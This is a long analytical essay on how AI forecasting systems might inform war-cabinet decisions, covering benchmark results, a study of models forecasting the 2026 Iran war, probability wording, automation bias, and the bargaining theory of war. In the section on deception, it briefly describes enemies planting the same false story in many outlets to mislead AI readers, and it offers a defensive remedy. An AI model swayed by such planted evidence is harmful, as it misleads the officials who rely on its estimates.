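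*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a ForecastBench entrant would do on market questions by simply submitting the displayed market price. ForecastBench converts the average Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50. In August 2026, submitting the price would have scored 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating it, scoring roughly 77 and 76. Similarly, Murphy's system clearly beat a simple combination of market prices and base rates over all questions, but not on market questions alone.

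A war cabinet's most important questions may have no market, so an AI system would have to forecast them without a market price. The benchmark's models scored 68.1 when they were given the market price and only 51.5 when they were not, hardly better than answering 50 percent every time. Those models lacked the search tools and research procedures of the best systems, so the drop for a full AI forecaster would probably be smaller. A staff buying such a system should ask for its record on questions where it was given no market price.

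### Forecasting the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a more direct test in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the early days of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. They chose 11 dated points from 27 February, the day before the first strikes, to 6 March. At each point they gave several models only the news published up to then and asked for probabilities. The models had finished training before the war, so they could not have memorized what happened. The articles came from 12 news outlets, and their number grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last. The 42 questions with checkable answers included whether Iran would retaliate and whether Qatar's halt in gas production would raise prices.

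The models did best on economics and logistics. After attacks on oil tankers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by canceling coverage, even if Iran sank few ships. GPT-5.4 predicted that Europe and Asia would bid against each other for gas, which would leave poorer countries in South and Southeast Asia short first.

The models were less reliable on diplomacy and politics. On 27 February they all rated American strikes a serious prospect because of the military buildup. But when the researchers asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash gave that considerable weight, because mediators had reported "significant progress" in talks in Geneva. The bombing began the next day. Claude had given diplomacy a much lower chance, which was consistent with its answer about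 strikes.

Gemini also gave a much higher chance than the other models that Britain would join the war directly. Opposition politicians' demands for this influenced its estimate, while Claude's and GPT-5.4's estimates gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes and the absence of British warships from the Gulf. Gemini overestimated the chance that Iran would formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, too. Claude rated withdrawal unlikely because it would invite immediate escalation. In these cases, a staff that consulted only one model would not have known that another model's estimate differed.

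The study is weak evidence about accuracy. The researchers mainly analyzed the models' reasoning and treated the probabilities as a secondary check. They recorded an event as not happening if it had not occurred by the time they wrote, sometimes only a week or so later. The models worked from a fixed set of articles, without the search procedure of a full AI forecaster. Many of the questions were vague. "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?" has no date, and yes is a fair answer even if the chance is tiny. "Directly involved" might mean that Britain bombed Iran or that it shot down a drone. Some of the differences between the models' answers may therefore have come from different interpretations of the question.

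### What the tournaments leave out

Leaders mostly need *conditional* estimates, such as the chance of a wider war if they strike and the chance if they do not. Several companies already sell these estimates, but their accuracy is unproven. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reported in November that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a better test.

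Even an accurate conditional probability may not show what a strike would *cause*. Suppose there have been 200 crises, half of them severe. Leaders ordered strikes in 80 of the severe crises and 10 of the mild ones. Half of the severe crises and a tenth of the mild ones became wars, with or without a strike. War then followed 41 of the 90 strikes, or 46 percent, but only 19 of the 110 crises without a strike, or 17 percent. A system that learned from this record would make strikes look very dangerous, but only because leaders ordered them more often in crises that were already more likely to become wars.

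The remedy is to ask for the chance of war with and without a strike in a crisis as severe as the present one. An AI system can estimate both for hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which no human team could do. Nobody has shown how well this works, because a real crisis can't be replayed. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

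*Rare events* raise a different problem because Murphy's system cannot give a probability below 2 percent. It would give the same figure for a nuclear risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000. If a staff used it to estimate the risk of nuclear use in each of the next twelve months and got 2 percent every time, the risk for the year would come to about 22 percent. Tournament scores hardly reveal this fault, because Brier scores differ so little between probabilities near zero. The limit protects against extreme overconfidence on ordinary questions, but a staff should remove it, or at least know about it, before asking about catastrophes.

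Human and AI forecasters can also both misjudge unprecedented events. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen, but he describes it as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress.

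*Secret evidence* is missing from all these tests. If a staff gave a system intercepted messages and agents' reports, its track record on public information would no longer be a safe guide, because the system might trust an unreliable informant as much as a news agency. The staff would need to test the system on their own past questions. They would also have to keep their questions secret. Murphy's program sends its searches to a commercial search engine and reaches its models through an outside company, so a government that used it to ask about a planned raid might reveal the plan.

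*Deception* may be the hardest problem, because an enemy can publish material meant to mislead AI systems. The Geneva reports misled two models without anyone needing to target them. An enemy that expected AI systems to read the news could place the same false story in twenty outlets, hoping that each copy would count as new evidence. In an experiment that shows how easily this could happen, Murphy had a model rate how well each batch of search results fitted a "yes" and a "no", then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. The most accurate version gave each batch only about a third of its apparent weight, and one likely reason is that search results repeat one another. A staff can ask the system which original source each claim comes from, and what the probability would be without that source.

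### What models mean by "possible"

A staff may also ask a model to give a probability in words, or to summarize reports that do. In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models on 11 verbal expressions of probability. They asked each model ten times to assign each expression a number from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was over "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most on that word. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50 percent. Kent's rule that "possible" should carry no odds therefore makes even more sense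 when a machine is writing.

The models also gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did to most of the other expressions, including "unlikely" and "improbable". When the researchers also asked for an explanation, each model's answers varied less, but the differences between models grew. The researchers also had each model turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. Most models came back to roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

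A model may also interpret a probability word differently depending on the statement it is attached to. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier research in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but much less. If a report calls an attack "likely", a model summarizing it might therefore raise or lower the odds to match its own estimate, and the summary's reader would have no way of noticing.

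Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use words for probability in their own answers. They built a table of what 115 expressions mean to people, then had models answer mathematics, science and medical questions and express their uncertainty in words. In seven of eight tests, the usual human meanings of those words gave some indication of which answers were right. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they were worse than guessing. The models tended to write "possible" when their confidence was considerably higher than that of a person using the word.

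The researchers ignored the human meanings and learned from each model's record how often its answers were right when it used each expression. This predicted errors much better than other methods that need only one answer from the model. But their questions had known answers, and a model may not use "likely" in the same way about an enemy's plans as about a chemistry problem. A new version of the model might also use the words differently, so the staff would have to test it again. It is simpler to have the system give percentages and leave any conversion into the official terms to the staff. When a report already contains probability words, the summary should quote them and name the agency that wrote the report.

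## How leaders and their staffs read an AI system's figure

In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took this to mean that no human was involved. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a fuller account of the speech, does not make that claim. Neither article gives the report's subject or mentions whether it contained any odds.

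Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for analysts. According to Semafor, he said they will be part of all the agency's analytic software within two years. They would edit drafts, compare them with the agency's standards and "help draft key judgments", but they would not do the analysts' thinking. The key judgments usually include an estimate's odds and are the part a busy leader is most likely to read. A president may therefore soon read a probability that AI generated and an analyst approved, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved.

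American agencies have had rules for citing AI output since December 2024. MeriTalk reported that the rules cover both generative AI and classification models, which sort items such as photographs into categories. Analysts must describe the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it, according to a guide by Pangea Research. The same model can give a different answer if someone changes the prompt or the settings, according to the guide. But the rules are about public and commercial information, so they are less useful for a system that draws on reports from human agents.

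A citation also helps only those who read it, and a president is unlikely to search the source notes for a model's version number. Under an older American directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should preferably describe a source's quality in the main text. If agencies applied that rule to AI, they would print the system's track record beside its figure.

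Sometimes even the analyst does not know that AI was involved. McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, pointed out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that a tool may have produced the findings an analyst relies on. McMahon wanted the official standards to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment. These analysts would also have to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, so the leader would at least have a person to question.

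### What is known about leaders

No public study appears to have tested how heads of government interpret an AI system's probabilities. In the closest study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) asked 16 senior British officials to respond to an imaginary threat to an election using invented results from an AI classifier. The exercise was part of a project for the British government.

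The participants examined the AI's findings much more critically than they would normally examine intelligence, and they wanted other sources to confirm them. They also trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. The officials who understood the technology led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide.

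A single exercise with sixteen people is weak evidence, and the participants may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to become less cautious as they get used to AI. A leader in 2026 who has used a chatbot every day for years may be much less suspicious than the officials were in January 2024.

Some evidence comes from how one prime minister coped with figures from other kinds of models. According to Hughes and colleagues, Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled to understand important terms, statistics and charts during the pandemic. A leader who struggles in this way depends on aides to explain what a figure means, and can easily adopt an aide's misreading.

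### What "90 percent confidence" can mean

If an aide tells a prime minister that an AI system "predicts an attack with 90 percent confidence", the prime minister will probably take this to mean a 90 percent chance of attack. That may be right, but the number could have come from several other places.

The figure might be the system's accuracy in tests. Suppose ten of 100 past crises ended in an attack, and the system correctly predicted the outcome of 90 of the 100. It could have done this by predicting five of the ten attacks and raising five false alarms. Only half of its ten warnings would then have been right, so a new warning would mean roughly a 50 percent chance of attack. A program that always predicted peace would also have been right 90 times.

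The number might also be a classifier's score. A program that examines satellite photographs might label a vehicle a missile launcher with a score of 0.90. If the staff checked a hundred vehicles with similar scores and found only sixty launchers, the chance that this one is a launcher would be about 60 percent. Even if it is a launcher, the enemy might have moved it for an exercise rather than an attack.

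Finally, an intelligence officer might take "confidence" in its official sense, to mean how well supported the judgment is. On that reading, the aide has not given the odds of an attack.

Researchers have given "confidence" further meanings. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts combine a model's accuracy and its past consistency into a "statistical confidence" rating, to help them choose the official terms for likelihood and analytic confidence. The rating might help analysts, but a minister who saw it could find "confidence" used in two senses on the same page. In the experiments on aircraft identification described below, "high confidence" meant only that an adviser had been extensively tested. Staff would do better to avoid the word and write "a 90 percent chance of attack", "right in 90 of 100 test cases" or "a score of 0.90 for this vehicle".

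Nobody knows how often officials confuse these meanings. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a guide for intelligence analysts, argues that most analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models provide.

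### Decimals and long explanations

An AI system may put the chance of an attack at 73.4 percent. A minister who would not take such a precise figure seriously from a general may accept it from a machine because it looks like the result of a calculation. But the figure may only be an average of several runs of the system. If five runs gave 61, 70, 74, 79 and 83 percent, their average would be 73.4, and the 22-point gap between the lowest and highest would make the decimal meaningless. The staff should report "about 75 percent" and mention the spread. They should round less when the probability is near zero.

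The figure also does not show how far the system extrapolated beyond past cases. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* distinguishes estimates that extend patterns in existing data from predictions based on how something works. A system might give the same 30 percent for a border dispute that closely resembles fifty earlier ones and for the first full-scale war between two nuclear powers. The second figure depends much more on assumptions, so the staff should tell the leader how many similar cases there have been.

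Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people trust a language model's answers more, even when the answers were no more accurate. A two-page argument for a 75 percent estimate may therefore persuade a cabinet more than a two-line one, even though both give the same odds and rest on the same evidence.

Other research suggests that explanations can help. They led Israeli military personnel to evaluate a machine's recommendations more thoughtfully in an experiment described below.

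An explanation is most useful when the reader can check it. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. An AI summarizing the report might write that the suspect drove "evasively", or that he ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A reader can check the second version against the original report and decide whether the man was evading anyone or just driving badly. Similarly, "the enemy has moved fuel to the border and canceled leave" is more useful to a leader than "the enemy is preparing to attack".

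### Counting the same reports twice

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent and then learns that an AI system's estimate is 80 percent. If the analyst treats the system's estimate as separate evidence and assumes that both estimates started from even odds, he or she will multiply odds of 1.5 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and get 6 to 1, or about 86 percent.

But if the analyst and the system have read the same reports, they have only interpreted the same evidence differently. Averaging the log-odds of their two estimates gives odds of about 2.45 to 1 (the square root of 6), or 71 percent. A leader who had decided to call up the reserves at 80 percent or higher would do so after hearing 86 percent but not after hearing 71.

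The mistake can be larger when attacks are rare. If both estimates started from a base rate of 20 percent, or odds of 0.25 to 1, treating them as independent means multiplying their odds and dividing by the base-rate odds, so that the base rate counts only once. This gives 1.5 × 4 ÷ 0.25, or 24 to 1, which is 96 percent, although neither the analyst nor the machine went above 80 percent. Few officials would do this arithmetic, but someone who thinks "the computer agrees with me, so I can be surer" makes the same mistake by instinct.

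Staff can easily miss that reports share a source. Three agencies might consult the same model and report three matching figures. An analyst might also copy a machine's judgment into a report, which a second system then treats as a human source. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model's output feeds another. The American citation rules offer some protection, since analysts who get data from an intermediary must name its original producer.

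Ellis wants the CIA to use several companies' models so that no single company can restrict its work. This does not solve the problem. A second model may catch the first one's mistakes, but it adds no evidence if both read the same ten reports.

A better test is to run the system again without the reports the analysts used. If its figure falls from 80 percent to roughly the base rate, it had little evidence that the analysts lacked, and the staff should average the two estimates. If it stays at 80, most of its evidence is probably separate, perhaps thousands of local news items that nobody on the staff had time to translate. In that case 71 percent would be too low, and the analysts should read that evidence and estimate again.

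### Too much trust, or too little?

Armed forces have trusted older machines both too much and too little. In 2003 errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification equipment contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

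Horowitz and Kahn tested how ordinary people respond to an AI system's advice in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Among people who received AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much. That is plausible, but changing an answer doesn't always show too much trust, because some people changed from a wrong answer to a right one.

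In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
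| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, a difference that barely affected the public. West Point's training may explain these results, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

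Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as distrust of good advice, and conclude that it was far more common than excessive trust. The numbers do not support this well. The cadets' figure in that row is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The 44.4 percent therefore probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and sensibly kept it.

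Stronger evidence of distrust comes from Israel, where researchers built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses to choose targets and tested it on 2,015 military personnel. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence that participants were too reluctant to follow the system, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this reluctance. Some participants may have been objecting to the likely civilian deaths rather than to the machine, and a cabinet might want its officers to hesitate in such cases.

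Officers' trust also seems to depend on how an AI system is used and supervised. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023 about AI for strategic decisions and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all influenced their trust. But he asked about hypothetical systems and did not observe how officers used a figure.

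In the experiment closest to a leader's task, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019) had people make numerical estimates, gave them advice and let them revise. One question asked for the probability of sanctions in response to cyberattacks (quoted in Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*). Everyone received the same advice, but half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a person. Ordinary people relied more on the advice when told it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters, whom NSI identifies as national security professionals, relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

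The newer experiments therefore weaken the assumption that officers will simply obey a machine. They tested quick identifications, targeting decisions and general attitudes, so they do not show how a cabinet would treat a percentage from a modern AI forecaster. The best AI forecasters now roughly match top human forecasters on short-term public questions, so ignoring them on those questions probably reduces accuracy more than it did in 2019. The same skepticism would be reasonable for an AI estimate of the chance of a nuclear war, because no system has a useful record on that question.

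### When the machine writes first

In the aircraft and forecasting experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst who starts from an AI's draft of the key judgment may never form a separate opinion. If the AI writes that an attack is "likely" and the analyst only improves the wording, the leader will think that both of them judged the attack likely, when only the AI made an estimate.

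In a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, McMahon warned that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that analysts who are short of time may accept them without checking. McMahon was also concerned that AI would shape how analysts define a problem and draw them toward the most common interpretations. The article didn't test these claims in an experiment, but it cites studies of other office workers, some of whom produced worse work with AI because they let its judgment replace their own.

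The journal article recommended marking which parts of an assessment came from AI, recording the prompts, consulting several models and keeping logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes. These steps would help an investigator after a failure. To prevent failures, analysts should write down their own probability before they see the AI system's.

This would also show how much the AI influences them. If an analyst starts at 60 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 and moves to 65, she has moved 5 of the 20 points between the two, so she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 25 percent. After a few hundred questions, the staff could calculate whether a higher or lower weight would have produced better Brier scores. They could then correct their habits without guessing whether they resemble the cadets, the public or the experienced forecasters.

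### A briefing entry for an AI figure

A leader needs enough information to understand the figure and to see whether it adds anything to the analysts' judgment. The numbers in the entry below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The neighboring army sends at least 1,000 soldiers across the border |
| Condition | We do not send reinforcements |
| Date | By 30 June; estimate made on 1 June |
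| Figure | About a 70 percent chance; five runs gave 62 to 77 percent |
| Record on similar questions | Of 50 events that this version called 65 to 75 percent likely, 33 happened; only four of the 50 were attacks |
| Evidence shared with human analysts | Eight of its ten most important reports; without those eight, it gives 35 percent, close to the base rate of 30 |
| What would move it | Field hospitals at the border by 10 June (a 60 percent chance) would raise it to 80 percent; if none appear, it would fall to 55 |
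| Analysts' own figure | 60 percent, recorded before they saw the AI's |

The system's record shows that it is fairly well calibrated on questions of this general kind, but gives little evidence of how well calibrated it is on attacks. The line on shared evidence is there so that the leader doesn't treat the 70 percent as independent support for the analysts' 60 percent. The possible new figures are consistent with the present one, since 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 55 = 70.

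A briefer with only half a minute could say, "If we send no reinforcements, our analysts think there's about a 60 percent chance of an attack by 30 June. The AI system's estimate is 70 percent, but it's based mostly on the same reports. We should know more by 10 June, when we'll see whether they have moved field hospitals to the border."

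## Could well-calibrated estimates temper optimism about going to war?

War damages both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could usually both do better by settling beforehand. A common explanation for war is that each side expects to win. If that is right, more accurate estimates, perhaps from AI forecasters, could prevent some wars. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a hard test of this idea, because American advisers had given President Trump several warnings that proved accurate.

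### How optimism can lead to war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Political scientists call it *mutual optimism* when the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. Blainey blamed the optimism on national moods, patriotic fervor and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men.

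Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed how optimism can rule out a settlement. In negotiations, a state will accept no less than it expects to gain from war, minus the cost of fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. State A puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, so it demands at least 70 − 10, or 60. State B puts its own chance at 60 percent, so it demands at least 50. Their demands add up to at least 110, which is more than the territory is worth.

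| | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A demands | B demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both optimistic | 70% | 60% | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| In agreement | 60% | 40% | 50 | 30 | 80 |

If they agree on the odds, any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. More generally, a settlement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 100 percent plus both sides' costs, or 120 percent here. A little mutual optimism therefore doesn't rule out a settlement, but optimism about costs can be as dangerous as optimism about victory. States that put their chances at 65 and 45 percent can settle if each expects war to cost 10, because together they demand only 90. If each expects a short war that costs only 2, they demand 106 and cannot settle.

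Fearon gave three reasons why governments might disagree about the odds. Emotion may bias them, the question may be so complex that competent analysts reach different answers, or each side may know things that the other does not. An AI forecaster could plausibly help with bias and complexity, but it could do much less about information that one side keeps secret.

Dominic Johnson, a political scientist who has emphasized bias, and his colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Two hundred volunteers played in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, they predicted where they would rank among all the players. On average they placed themselves well above the middle, which cannot be true of a whole group. Those who expected to do best were more likely to attack without provocation,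 and they tended to do worse. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone had higher expectations, but this pattern disappeared within each sex, so the researchers could not tell whether the hormone or some other difference between men and women was responsible.

The experiment fits Blainey's theory, but the players were volunteers with little at stake. The researchers also did not correct anyone's expectations, so the results do not show that accurate estimates would have led players to attack less.

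### The case for machine estimates

An AI forecaster with a good record should be less overconfident than the officials in Friedman's survey. Leaders can check its record on past questions, which they can rarely do for a general or a foreign ally.

An AI system also has no career to protect. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates. The firing followed the release of a council memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelan immigrants, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts who remember the firing may hesitate to write that a president's favored war will probably fail. Officials can still replace an AI system or rewrite its instructions until they like the answer, but a log of its earlier answers would make such changes easier to detect.

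The most ambitious hope is that both sides would accept the same estimate. Fearon cites the argument that fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Two governments that ran the same model on the same evidence would get roughly the same answer, and a mediator could present it to both. Iran's leaders would be unlikely to trust an estimate from a model hosted by an American company, but both sides could run a model that anyone can download.

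### The case against

Rival governments have different evidence and good reasons not to share it. In late February 2026, the Americans and Israelis learned that Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would be meeting other top officials above ground in daylight, which greatly improved their chance of killing him. If they had revealed this to strengthen their position in negotiations, he could have moved the meeting. A shared forecast would have been wrong without this information, but including it would have given the secret away. Each side could also feed the system false evidence to make itself look stronger.

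Even a perfectly calibrated state may decide that a risk of war is worth taking. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), use a model in which state A makes an offer to state B without knowing how strong B is. For example, the two states might be dividing something worth 100, and B might have a 70 percent chance of winning a war if its army is strong, or 40 percent if it is weak. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, a strong B will accept nothing below 60 and a weak B nothing below 30. Offering 60 guarantees peace and leaves A with 40. Offering 30 leaves A with 70 if B is weak but leads to war if B is strong, and A can expect only 20 from that war (a 30 percent chance of winning 100, minus the 10 lost by fighting).

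If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 45 to A on average, which is better than the 40 it would get by offering 60. A will therefore make the low offer, and war will follow in half of such cases, even though A's estimate was perfectly calibrated. A offers 60 only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is above 60 percent. To prevent these wars, an AI system would need to be good at telling strong opponents from weak ones (discrimination) as well as being well calibrated.

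States can also fight when they agree on all the odds. For example, A might have a 60 percent chance of winning this year but only 40 percent next year, because B is building missiles. War now is worth 50 to A, but next year B could force A to accept as little as 30. B could promise not to, but A could not enforce the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive wars. A more accurate forecast of B's growing strength could make A more eager to attack.

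A sound estimate can encourage war more directly, by showing that an attack would be easy. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) describes a computer simulation in which overconfident states came to dominate the others. This was partly because unbiased states attacked only when they had a very large advantage, so they passed up wars they would probably have won. Real governments are far more complicated than simulated ones, but some leaders stay at peace because they underestimate their own strength, and calibration would correct that mistake too.

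Leaders can choose which estimate to listen to. If five systems put the chance of success at 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65 percent, a president who wants a war can quote the 65. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. A traditional rule holds that a just war needs a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, grants that this rule looks well suited to a system that calculates probabilities, but argues against optimism on this point.

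### What Trump heard before the Iran war

The fullest account of the decision is New York Times reporting, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On 11 February, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the case for war in the White House Situation Room. His team described conditions that pointed to almost certain victory. They said that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile program in a few weeks and would leave the regime too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. They rated the chance that Iran would strike American interests in neighboring countries as minimal. They also said that bombing, together with riots that Israeli intelligence would help start, might allow the opposition to overthrow the government. Trump responded to the presentation by saying, "Sounds good to me."

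American analysts split these claims into four parts and assessed them overnight. They judged that the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. CIA director John Ratcliffe called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", but he remained very interested in the first two aims.

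Written assessments followed from the National Intelligence Council and the CIA. About a week before the attack, the council concluded that even a large-scale assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Times of Israel reports that the White House would not say whether Trump had received this report. The CIA considered what would happen if Khamenei died. Banco (2026) wrote in one version of a Reuters story that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, "would likely" replace him, and in another version that they "could".

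The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Gabbard had warned Trump in person a few days before the war. She told him that killing Khamenei could produce a government more willing to seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran might attack American forces and allies. Summaries of the article differ on how likely she said Iran was to close the Strait of Hormuz. ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) says Iran "would likely move to close" it, while The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* says only that it "might".

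General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned Trump that a long campaign would drain American weapons stocks and that securing the strait would be extremely difficult. He did not say whether Trump should attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also repeatedly assured Trump that they could manage any complications.

At the last meeting, on 26 February, Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised his support. Ratcliffe said of regime change, "If we just mean killing the supreme leader, we can probably do that." Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, advised against attacking if the goal was regime change, but thought the United States could destroy Iran's missile program. Trump gave the order the next afternoon.

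None of these accounts mentions a percentage, though the classified papers may contain some. The table compares the forecasts with events.

| Question | Israeli presentation | American advisers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the regime fall? | An uprising could topple it | Unlikely, or "farcical" | Khamenei died, his son succeeded him and the Guards kept control |
| Would Iran close the strait? | Too weak to do so | Likely, or possible | Closed to normal traffic by August and still dangerous in December |
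| Would Iran hit American forces? | Minimal chance | A serious risk | 18 Americans killed and 756 wounded by August |
| Could an attack cripple Iran's power to threaten its neighbors? | Yes, with its missile program gone in weeks | Achievable | Iran attacked Bahrain in November |

Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June meant to end it, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by late November talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports and had escorted more than 4,000 merchant ships out through the strait. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

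### Did he ignore the warnings, or were they too vague?

Many critics think Trump ignored good advice. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, attributes the failure to each stage of the president's decision-making, not to the agencies' analysis. Eric Brewer, a former national security official, told the Wall Street Journal that "this was all predictable and predicted". But the agencies' record was not perfect. They thought the United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors, but Iran was still attacking them nine months later.

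Some of the evidence for the warnings also comes from anonymous officials who spoke after the war had gone badly and had reason to want to look wise. The reports on the CIA and the National Intelligence Council are stronger evidence because they appeared in the first days of the war, before anyone knew how it would turn out.

Alternatively, the advisers may have expressed their warnings too vaguely for Trump to weigh them. "Could" conveys no odds, and "unlikely" can mean a chance as high as 45 percent on the official American scale. If the National Intelligence Council meant a chance that high, a president who badly wanted regime change might have found the odds attractive. Ratcliffe's "farcical" suggests a chance close to zero, but nobody can tell from these words whether the CIA and the council disagreed.

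Caine's advice had a similar problem. He might warn Trump about one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. He meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think the second canceled the first. Separate probabilities would have made this mistake harder to make. Caine could have said (these numbers are invented), "The bombs raise our chance of destroying the launch sites from 80 to 95 percent. There is still a 60 percent chance that Iran closes the strait."

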